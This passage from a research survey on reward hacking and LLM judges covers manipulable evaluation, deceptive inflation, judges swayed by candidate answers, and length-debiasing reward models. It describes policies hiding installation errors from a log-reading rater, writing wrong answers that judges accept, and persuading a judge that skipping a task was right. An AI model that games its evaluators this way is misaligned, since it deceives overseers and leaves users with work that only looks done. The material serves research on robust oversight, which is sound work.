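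Hiding information from a judge can help only if at least one of the two assumptions fails. Both failed for Kenton and colleagues' judge, which favoured long critiques, so the critic learned to write them.

### Evidence that people can fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse the first failure on its own, with a designer who reasons correctly. For example, a search engine's designer wants to rank websites by quality but sees only their text and metadata, which the owners can adjust. Each site has a natural score η, which stands for its quality, and its owner has a gaming ability γ. If the designer ranks sites by βx + β₀, the owner raises the visible score x to

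x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The more weight β the designer gives the score, the more the owners inflate it.

If all owners had the same gaming ability, the designer could subtract the inflation and lose nothing. The trouble is that abilities differ, so a high score may belong to a good site or to a mediocre one with a skilled owner. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, that m is 1, and that β₀ corrects for the average inflation. The average squared error is then

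(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight, and the second is the error from uneven inflation.

Before anyone games the score, the best weight is 1. A designer who keeps that weight after the owners respond has an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight once the owners respond is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. The owners inflate less at that weight, so the data become more reliable and seem to justify a weight of 0.74. The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because the owners would respond to a higher one with more inflation.

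Developers who fit a reward model once and then freeze it are like the designer who keeps the original weight. In the example, re-estimating the weight produces most of the improvement, and then holding it below the estimate adds only a little. This is consistent with the image experiment, where training the judge on views the agents had chosen made it much less vulnerable.

In this model, the best weight never reaches zero, however easy the score is to manipulate. When the weight is very small, owners hardly inflate the score, so it is almost pure evidence. The model therefore supports giving less weight to evidence that people can fake, and hiding it only when the designer can't control the weight. Designers often lack that control when the judge is a person or a language model. A developer can ask such a judge to care less about length, but can't set the weight to 0.59.

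### Hiding the details behind a score

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) extends the model to several features and finds that hiding them from the judge can be useful even if the judge reasons perfectly. A credit-scoring company sees all of a borrower's features and gives a bank only a single numerical score. Each feature is the sum of the borrower's true quality, a random error and whatever the borrower has faked. Faking a feature by an amount d costs the borrower d²/(2δ), where δ is the borrower's ability to fake that feature. If the score gives the feature a weight of b, the borrower's best choice is to fake it by bδ.

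In Ball's main example, two features are equally informative before any faking, but borrowers' ability to fake the second varies twice as much. A bank that saw both features would give them weights of 0.338 and 0.285. The best score uses 0.350 and 0.273, which reduces faking of the second feature, where faking does more damage. If the bank could see the features, it would then want to raise the second weight to 0.289, and borrowers would expect this and fake more. A bank that sees only the score can't separate the two features, so it accepts the score, and borrowers can trust that the second weight will stay low.

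The benefit is small, as the average squared errors for three kinds of bank show. The columns compare two cases in which the bank or the scoring company uses both features with a case in which only the first is available:

| Bank | Both features, second varies 2 times as much | Both features, second varies 5 times as much | First feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights that were best before faking | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.563 |
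| Adjusts its weights to the faking | 0.377 | 0.423 | 0.547 |
| Sees only the best score | 0.376 | 0.420 | 0.547 |

With both features and no faking, the error would be 0.333. Removing the second feature helps only the bank that doesn't adjust, and only if the ability to fake that feature varies more than about 4.2 times as much as the ability to fake the first. A bank that adjusts loses far more from missing the evidence than it gains from avoiding the faking.

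Ball also considers two other ways to discourage faking. Adding randomness to a linear score doesn't make decisions more accurate. Keeping the scoring rule secret might help if it makes everyone fake less, but it could make faking more uneven if people form different beliefs about the rule.

Unlike these borrowers, a policy need not weigh the cost of faking, but the same mathematics applies to RLHF. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers to one question follow a bell curve with variance δ. If training shifts the curve by d without changing its shape, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is proportional to d²/(2δ), which has the same form as Ball's cost. A policy can therefore fake length more easily on questions where its answers already vary more in length, and its answers to those questions grow more. The judge could allow for an equal increase in all answers, so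 the error comes from this uneven growth. Algorithms that compare only answers to the same question avoid this error, though they still make the answers longer.

### Leaving terms out of a reward

Nobody wanted to reward length or tone for their own sake. Designers may also leave out things they do want, perhaps because these are hard to measure, and hope that a simpler reward is still safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward is almost always hackable, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

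For the cleaning robot with three equally valuable rooms, a proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

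The reason is that average reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often policy π takes that action in that situation, usually with less weight on later steps. A linear function rises fastest in one fixed direction. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Leaving a term out of the proxy changes its direction, and a policy that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make the harmful change.

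Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes every sufficiently small change to at least one of its policies. Over such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This holds even when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that act almost without randomness. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy can exist, and designers can sometimes ignore fine distinctions. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe for a robot with fixed plans. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third.

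The theorem is only a limited objection to hiding information from a judge, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts cases such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change. The theorem also isn't an objection to hiding something that was never part of the true reward. If a judge rewards both correctness and an assured tone but only correctness matters, hiding tone leaves the judge rewarding only correctness.

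### What happens when the judge can't see failures

A restriction is most dangerous when the policy can put its failures where the judge doesn't look. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF with a human rater who sees only part of what happened. The rater guesses the rest and prefers whatever seems better on average. Training then maximises how good the policy's behaviour looks to the rater instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both in comparison with the policy that is really best:

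- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes the rater overestimate it more, and it looks better than the best policy.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes the rater underestimate it less, but its true value is lower.

They compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but instead spends all of it proving how much work there was.

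Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If a worse policy looks better than the best one, this difference is larger for the worse policy, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

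In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software that lets programs run on the graphics card. The rater reads only a log. By adding a few characters to a command, the assistant can discard its error messages but keep its other messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either skipped the installation or hid its failure.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that a success is worth 7. A failure costs 5 if the log shows it and 6 if the assistant hides it. The rater thinks there is a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure, so silence seems to be worth −3:

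| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −3.0 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these values, training stops favouring hiding only when the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. A rater who knew exactly what the policy does would be certain of this, because the policy never skips the installation. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF would then avoid this problem, but they consider that much knowledge unrealistic.

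More suspicion doesn't always help. In the second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a library for the programming language Python. The ordinary log is silent after a success and reports any error. A verbose option also reports successes, but at a length that the rater dislikes. Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed, that a success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, and that a failure costs 1:

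| What the assistant does | True average value | Value if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success | Value if the rater is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the ordinary log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The assistant learns to skip the work if the rater is trusting, and to print long logs (overjustification) if the rater is suspicious. No level of trust makes the best policy look best, because skipping the work always produces silence, while an honest attempt sometimes produces an error.

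Developers could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, and took those beliefs into account when learning the reward. This led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so separate values for the two situations couldn't be learned from the ratings. Real raters' beliefs would be much harder to specify, and the simulated tasks had very few steps.

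### Showing the reward model more

The simpler remedy is to show the judge what it was missing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tried this on explanations that conceal how a model reached its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B math problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. With that instruction in the prompt, a reward model scored correct answers lower when they admitted using the book than when they didn't mention it. In a second task, Llama had to choose "he" or "she" for a person in a given profession without relying on stereotypes.

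When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of answers that mentioned using the book fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. When the book instead contained the solution to an unrelated problem, accuracy with the best of 16 was only 78.2%. Many of the correct answers therefore depended on a solution that the explanations didn't mention.

Ferreira and colleagues used this comparison to inform the reward model, running each problem with and without the solution in the book. If the model was right only when the solution was there, they added a sentence to its answer saying it had used the book. Accuracy in the best-of-16 test then fell to 87.4%, which closed 39% of the gap to the version without the solution. A similar sentence about stereotypes closed 65% of the gap in the pronoun task. A broader rule, which added the sentence whenever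 the two runs gave different answers, closed only 9% and 25% of the gaps, respectively.

They also trained the model on the reward model's preferences and counted misleading explanations. An explanation was misleading if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden cue was present and did not mention the cue. These are the rates for the larger of two reward models, taking the majority of 16 answers to each question:

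| Task | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Admission if the answers differ | Admission if the cue led to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Pronouns | 12.7% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 15.2% |

The extra information reduced misleading explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary training. The two exceptions were in mathematics, when the model gave only one answer per problem. The method undid most of the damage from training in the pronoun task but less than half of it in mathematics. It also works only if developers know which cue the model might misuse and can remove it. Without knowing the cue, they couldn't tell the reward model what the explanation had left out.

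### A test for a proposed restriction

Before hiding something from a judge, developers should ask whether it carries more manipulation than evidence. The economic models suggest a way to measure this. Let q be the quality of an answer, x the item that developers might hide, b the weight the judge gives it, and s the rest of the judge's score. If the score is right on average with or without the item, including it changes the average squared error by

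b² · Var(x) − 2b · Cov(x, q − s)

The weight that minimises the error is b̂ = Cov(x, q − s) / Var(x). If b and b̂ are both positive, using the item therefore gives a larger error than ignoring it only when b is more than twice b̂. In the search-engine example, the owners' response to a weight of 1 lowers b̂ to 0.5. The weight is then exactly twice the ideal, so the designer does no better than by ignoring the score.

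The same test covers both exceptions to Blackwell's result. Uneven manipulation lowers b̂ by making x vary for reasons unrelated to quality, and a judge who reasons badly may set b too high. An item that carries no information about quality fails the test whenever the judge gives it positive weight. Error messages in a log usually pass because they are strong evidence of failure.

Developers have to estimate b̂ from the answers of a policy that has already trained against the judge. Before training, the ideal weight in the search-engine example appears to be 1. Developers also need ground truth to measure q, so if a task has no answer key, they would have to use the estimate from similar tasks that do.

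Whether hiding a feature helps also depends on whether the policy can instead manipulate the features that the judge still sees. In the case where the ability to fake the second feature varies twice as much, hiding that feature from the bank that adjusts its weights raises the weight on the first from 0.338 to 0.453. Borrowers then fake the first feature by about a third more. Wäldchen and colleagues' helper made a similar shift when they penalised it for revealing a person's sex.

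The policy may also move its failures into whatever the judge can no longer see, as Lang and colleagues' assistant did with its error messages. Hiding a log, a file or a step of the work creates this risk, but hiding tone does not. A word limit on critiques creates some of this risk too, because it can keep the judge from learning about a complicated flaw.

A calculation based on the old policy's answers can't predict these shifts. Training responds to the covariance between the score and each feature, which squared error doesn't measure exactly. Where ground truth exists, developers can check a restriction more directly by training one policy with the restriction and one without, then comparing how often each is right.

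## Judges that answer the question before reading the candidate's answer

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it reads things. Kenton and colleagues' judge read a solution that miscounted typing orders, then repeated the solution's argument and approved it. If a judge has to solve the problem before it reads the policy's answer, that answer can't influence the judge's solution.

### Rising scores with flat accuracy

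Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, one model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge:

1. The policy writes four answers to a problem, each with a final number and some brief working.
2. The judge reads the problem and one answer, without the correct answer, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
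3. Training makes the policy more likely to write an answer that the judge accepted than one that it rejected.

Zhou calls this self-play, though no opponent attacks the answers. The policy had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to miss. After two rounds of training on 128 problems each, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers to new problems, up from 71.6%, while the policy's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy and, on average, shorter than before, but contained arithmetic errors.

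As a control, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

How large that gap can become depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

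acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m ≤ 1 − a

When the policy's accuracy is 20.9%, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that accuracy can be at most 79 points, and the trained policy reached 73.5. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. Even a policy that is often wrong doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's weakness. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs but did not rise in two others.

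### Why larger and more varied judges didn't help

Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to other judges. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

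The policy trained against only the first judge, but its wrong answers became more convincing to all of them. Zhou argues that a judge without the correct answer scores how plausible an answer looks, and that different models rate similar answers as plausible. After training, the three judges on the panel unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their decisions had been independent.

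Zhou also proves that changing the voting rule can't solve this. If every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, so does any panel of those judges, unless an extra vote for an answer can turn acceptance into rejection, which no sensible rule would allow. The proof assumes that all judges share one scale of plausibility. In practice, training against the unanimous panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

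Zhou then told the original judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers because it could see the policy's answer while solving the problem.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy separates solving from comparing:

1. The judge receives only the problem and solves it.
2. It writes down a final answer, which it can't change later.
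3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two final answers match.

On 1,319 new problems, this judge accepted 97% of the trained policy's right answers and 1.0% of its wrong ones. In another version, the judge can see the policy's answer but must write its own before comparing the two. That judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers on a set of 128 problems. Hiding the answer is safer, because a visible answer could still influence the judge's solution if training rewarded the policy for writing answers that do this.

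A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong, then

f ≤ 1 − s

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted far fewer because its own wrong answers rarely matched the policy's.

Zhou divides judges into two kinds. A judge that commits to an answer independently is protected by its own accuracy, but if it scores an answer after reading it, its acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by up to 1 − a. Combining the two formulas limits this gap to (1 − a)(1 − s) for an independent judge, or about 5.5 points here instead of 79. Developers can also use the ceiling to test whether a judge is independent. If a judge accepts 71.9% of wrong answers but gets only 7% of the problems wrong, the policy's answer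 must have influenced its own.

Zhou also used the independent judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward hacking stopped, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat. The training may have been too short to show a benefit, since even rewarding only correct answers had raised accuracy by just 3 points.

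Some of the judge's improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from solving the problem before reading the answer. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the judges that read the answer first could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved first could reason for up to 2,048. The judge was also much more accurate than the policy, which had to answer without reasoning. This is the opposite of the situation developers face when they need to supervise a model stronger than its judge.

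### A worked comparison

Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and apply the rates that Zhou measured after training:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer first | 193 of 200 | 725 of 800 | 21% |
| Solves the problem first | 194 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 96% |

Being right raises a policy's chance of reward by 6 points with the first judge and by 96 points with the second.

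Suppose the questions are harder. When the judge solves them alone, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same tempting wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. A policy then earns the reward 30% of the time by giving the right answer and 50% of the time by giving the tempting one, so training teaches it to give the tempting one. A judge that read the answers first and kept the rates in the table would still have favoured the right answer slightly.

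In general, this rule rewards an answer as often as the judge gives it, so a policy gets the most reward by giving the judge's most common answer to each question. A judge that is right only 30% of the time can still train the policy to give the right answer, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. But the policy can't learn to be right where the judge's most common answer is wrong, which is a serious limit for anyone hoping to train a policy to surpass its judge.

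### When the judge can't solve the problem

Zhou found that solving programming problems before judging answers to them helped a larger judge but hurt a smaller one. Each judge chose the best of 16 programs, and Zhou measured how far its acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate. When the judges solved the problem first, this excess fell from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

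A stronger judge can fail in the same way. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge while another model repeatedly rewrote small programs to raise their score. Half the score came from the judge and half from visible tests. Gozel counted programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests:

| Task | Judge reads the program first | Judge solves the task first |
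|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The two numbers in each cell come from separate runs. On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge that read the program before solving the task itself described this behaviour accurately and gave it as a reason for full marks. On the second task, the solve-first judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so the judge rewarded programs with the same fault.

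Gozel proposes testing a judge in advance by having it solve each task a few times and running hidden tests on its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, and it accepted only 4 of 96 programs even when it read them first. A developer should therefore choose a judge by its accuracy on the task, not by its size. The method relied on a single solution from the judge, so Opus's low success rate also suggests that its perfect result on the interval task was partly luck. Gozel studied only four small tasks, and on the other two the programs were correct from the start. Gozel is also founding a company to assess automated judges.

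The comparison between the judge's answer and the candidate's should also be strict. Lyu and colleagues gave their judges the correct answers, but one judge still accepted an answer consisting only of an opening brace on 63% of problems. A program that compared final answers would have rejected it. Gozel found that none of the 24 standard judge set-ups where the rule could apply made the judge commit to an answer before reading the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, the method that failed in Zhou's tests.

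### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

Withholding only the explanation is a milder restriction, because the judge still sees the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured the effect of explanations on 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. There were 96 wrong and 84 right answers, and only the accompanying explanation changed:

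| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as a deliberately persuasive one. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. The difference between the two columns, which is a right answer's advantage over a wrong one, shrank only from 19 to about 17 points. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient but not much worse at telling right from wrong. The danger is greater in training, when a policy can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. In Zhou's experiment, the same difference fell from 31 to 6 points.

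Cai and colleagues tested one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges. Without an added instruction, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 24.4% when they saw a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and telling them to answer the question first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them about the explanation raised it only to about 25%, and asking them to summarise the explanation didn't help. The best instruction depended on the judge. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

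The judge was told to answer first but could still accept an answer that differed from its own. Requiring a match might have protected it better, but these judges would often have held candidates to a wrong answer, because the full group of 14 answered only 52% of the questions correctly.

A judge that can see what happened needs an explanation less. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the reasoning of web-browsing agents but kept their actions and screenshots the same. When the reasoning included invented claims of progress, two of the judges approved failed tasks more often, by 20 to 30 points. Changing only the style raised the approval rate by 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced its increase from 27 to 18 points. Hiding the reasoning should lose little useful information here, because the judge can use the screenshots to check whether the agent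 succeeded.

### Labels and earlier scores

Judges also respond to information that isn't about the answer. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose between two summaries. The judges saw no labels, true labels naming the kind of system that wrote each summary, the same labels swapped, or placebo badges that looked credible but meant nothing. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so a label gave no reason to prefer either.

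Compared with the blind judges, all five judges with true labels shifted only towards the summary that the label favoured. Three of them also did so with placebo badges. Swapped labels had almost no such effect, which is hard to explain if judges simply follow labels. These results don't show how large the shifts were. In a further test, the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then corrected the labels, and the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

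Requiring judges to write down and lock their evidence before scoring reduced these changes to between 5% and 22%. The method resembles committing to an answer, but it also works for summaries, which have no single correct version. Some of the stability may come from the judges' reluctance to choose. When they used this method and saw no labels, they called 82% to 94% of nearly equal pairs a tie. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

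Earlier scores can also bias a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and gave them a random low score for the previous attempt. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower ratings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 on a five-point scale, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning reduced the overall effect. Since the score was random, developers would lose nothing by leaving it out.

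### Judges that reason before scoring

Another approach lets the judge see everything but has it reason at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, many of which have no single correct answer. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores as a stand-in for ground truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate them. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, while others first reasoned in the style of the larger model.

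Policies hacked every judge that didn't reason. Their reward rose to nearly the maximum while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, though this happened later with larger judges. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, most sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read the outputs of one policy trained with a reasoning judge, they found it had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that avoiding it was right. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this trick did not stop it.

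The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. GPT-4.1 compares answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark, and on the creative-writing part this policy scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, and the judge used to train it had 4 billion. Policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

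This weakens Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use a stronger judge, kept out of training, when there is no answer key. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so they may have shared its weaknesses, but GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training. A judge's agreement with the stronger judge before training also didn't predict how well it would hold up. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, yet policies hacked it in the ordinary way.

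Judges that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning still led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b than those that averaged 43 or 200. Judges that had learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b were as vulnerable to ordinary hacking as those that didn't reason. All the reasoning judges could see the policy's output as they reasoned, so more reasoning did not make their verdicts independent of it.

### What withholding an explanation costs

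Some answers are hard to find but easy to check with help. A judge may be unable to factor 8,051, but if the policy explains that it is 83 × 97, the judge only has to multiply. A judge that must solve the problem first would reject this answer, and a judge that sees only the claim that 8,051 isn't prime might reject it too. With a long proof, the explanation may be the only practical way to check the answer. Withholding it then limits the judge to problems it can solve alone and loses the advantage of checking over solving, which debate tries to extend by adding a critic.

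Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured both the costs and the benefits of showing a judge the policy's reasoning. They used GSM8K and Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, with 500 questions from each. Their results imply these acceptance rates for answers by Qwen3-8B:

| Questions and judge | Right answers: answer only | Right answers: with reasoning | Wrong answers: answer only | Wrong answers: with reasoning |
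|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 76% | 99.8% | 40% | 87% |
| Facts, Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| Facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

On mathematics, withholding the reasoning made the judge reject nearly a quarter of right answers. Showing the reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but mostly because 94% of the answers were right. The gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 36 to 13 percentage points, so the more accurate judge would have given a weaker training signal. The figures for wrong answers are rough because there were only 30 of them.

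On factual questions, the stronger judges used the reasoning to catch errors, but they also rejected more right answers. The gap in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers grew slightly for DeepSeek and shrank for Claude. Developers therefore can't assume that a strong judge should always see the reasoning, and they should measure how it changes the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

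An independent answer is also less useful when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with a reference answer averaged 91.9% accuracy across right and wrong answers, compared with 64.5% for a judge with neither a reference nor background knowledge. But when the task was to find errors in summaries, the judge marked more correct sentences as errors when it had a reference summary, although the increase may have been due to chance. A judge that wrote its own essay and rejected every different one would make this problem much worse. For such tasks, developers could instead have the judge commit to its criteria in advance, as Zhou suggests, but a policy may still learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the task well.

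## Rewards that leave out length, style or part of the rubric

On open-ended tasks, developers usually score answers with a reward model or a rubric (a list of criteria for each prompt). Either can reward length and formatting for their own sake. A word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues set for critiques is little use when good answers vary in length, so researchers have tried to restrict what the reward takes into account.

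### How a reward model comes to pay for length

For each pair of answers to a prompt x, the training of a reward model r minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer that people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap in reward into a probability. Any feature that predicts the preferred answer lowers the loss, even if it isn't the reason for the preference. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer answer wins 80% of the time. A reward model could be 80% accurate on it just by counting tokens. If it used nothing else, it would minimise the loss by giving the longer answer ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more reward.

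*ODIN* (2024) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 86.8% of the pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but in only 39.3% of those where it was shorter.

Developers can rarely delete a feature such as length or style from the input. Every text has a length, and cutting all answers to the same length would remove content. They could instead subtract a per-token penalty from the reward. This helped in the *ODIN* experiments, but developers have to tune the penalty, and the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the policy trains. Alternatively, they could train a reward model whose score doesn't depend on length.

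### A separate score for length

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, or heads: r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, their sum has to predict people's preferences, and an additional loss pushes length into r_L:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

L is the number of tokens, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with length. Another term pushes the heads to rely on different parts of the model's internal representation. r_L can account for the raters' preference for longer answers, so r_Q doesn't have to. Developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q.

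This reduced the reward's correlation with length to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained this way also beat ordinary ones with answers of similar length when GPT-4 and eight students compared them. But the quality head still picked the preferred answer in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was longer and 45.4% where it was shorter. A score that ignored length should do well on the second group, because a short answer that beats a longer one has presumably won on content. The gap may remain because ODIN measures the correlation across answers to many prompts, whereas each preference compares two answers to one prompt.

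Pearson correlation also detects only straight-line relations. A score that favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones could have no correlation with length and still depend on it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information I, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. They maximise

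I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where b is a named attribute of the pair, such as which answer is longer, and λ sets how strongly training removes it. To estimate the second term, they train a small network to predict b from the reward model's internal representation. The penalty is the average log-probability that this network gives to the true value of b, minus the average it gives to values taken from randomly chosen pairs. Suppose b has two equally common values. If the network always gives the true one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero.

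Li and colleagues tested the method on length, format and sycophancy, and reported that it consistently beat earlier debiasing methods on tests of reward models and policies.

### An information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, don't name any feature in advance. They limit how much the reward model's internal representation S can retain about the answers X, beyond what it needs to predict the preference Y:

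maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

In practice, the model turns each answer into a set of random numbers, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation τ, and computes the reward from them. Each number adds a penalty of

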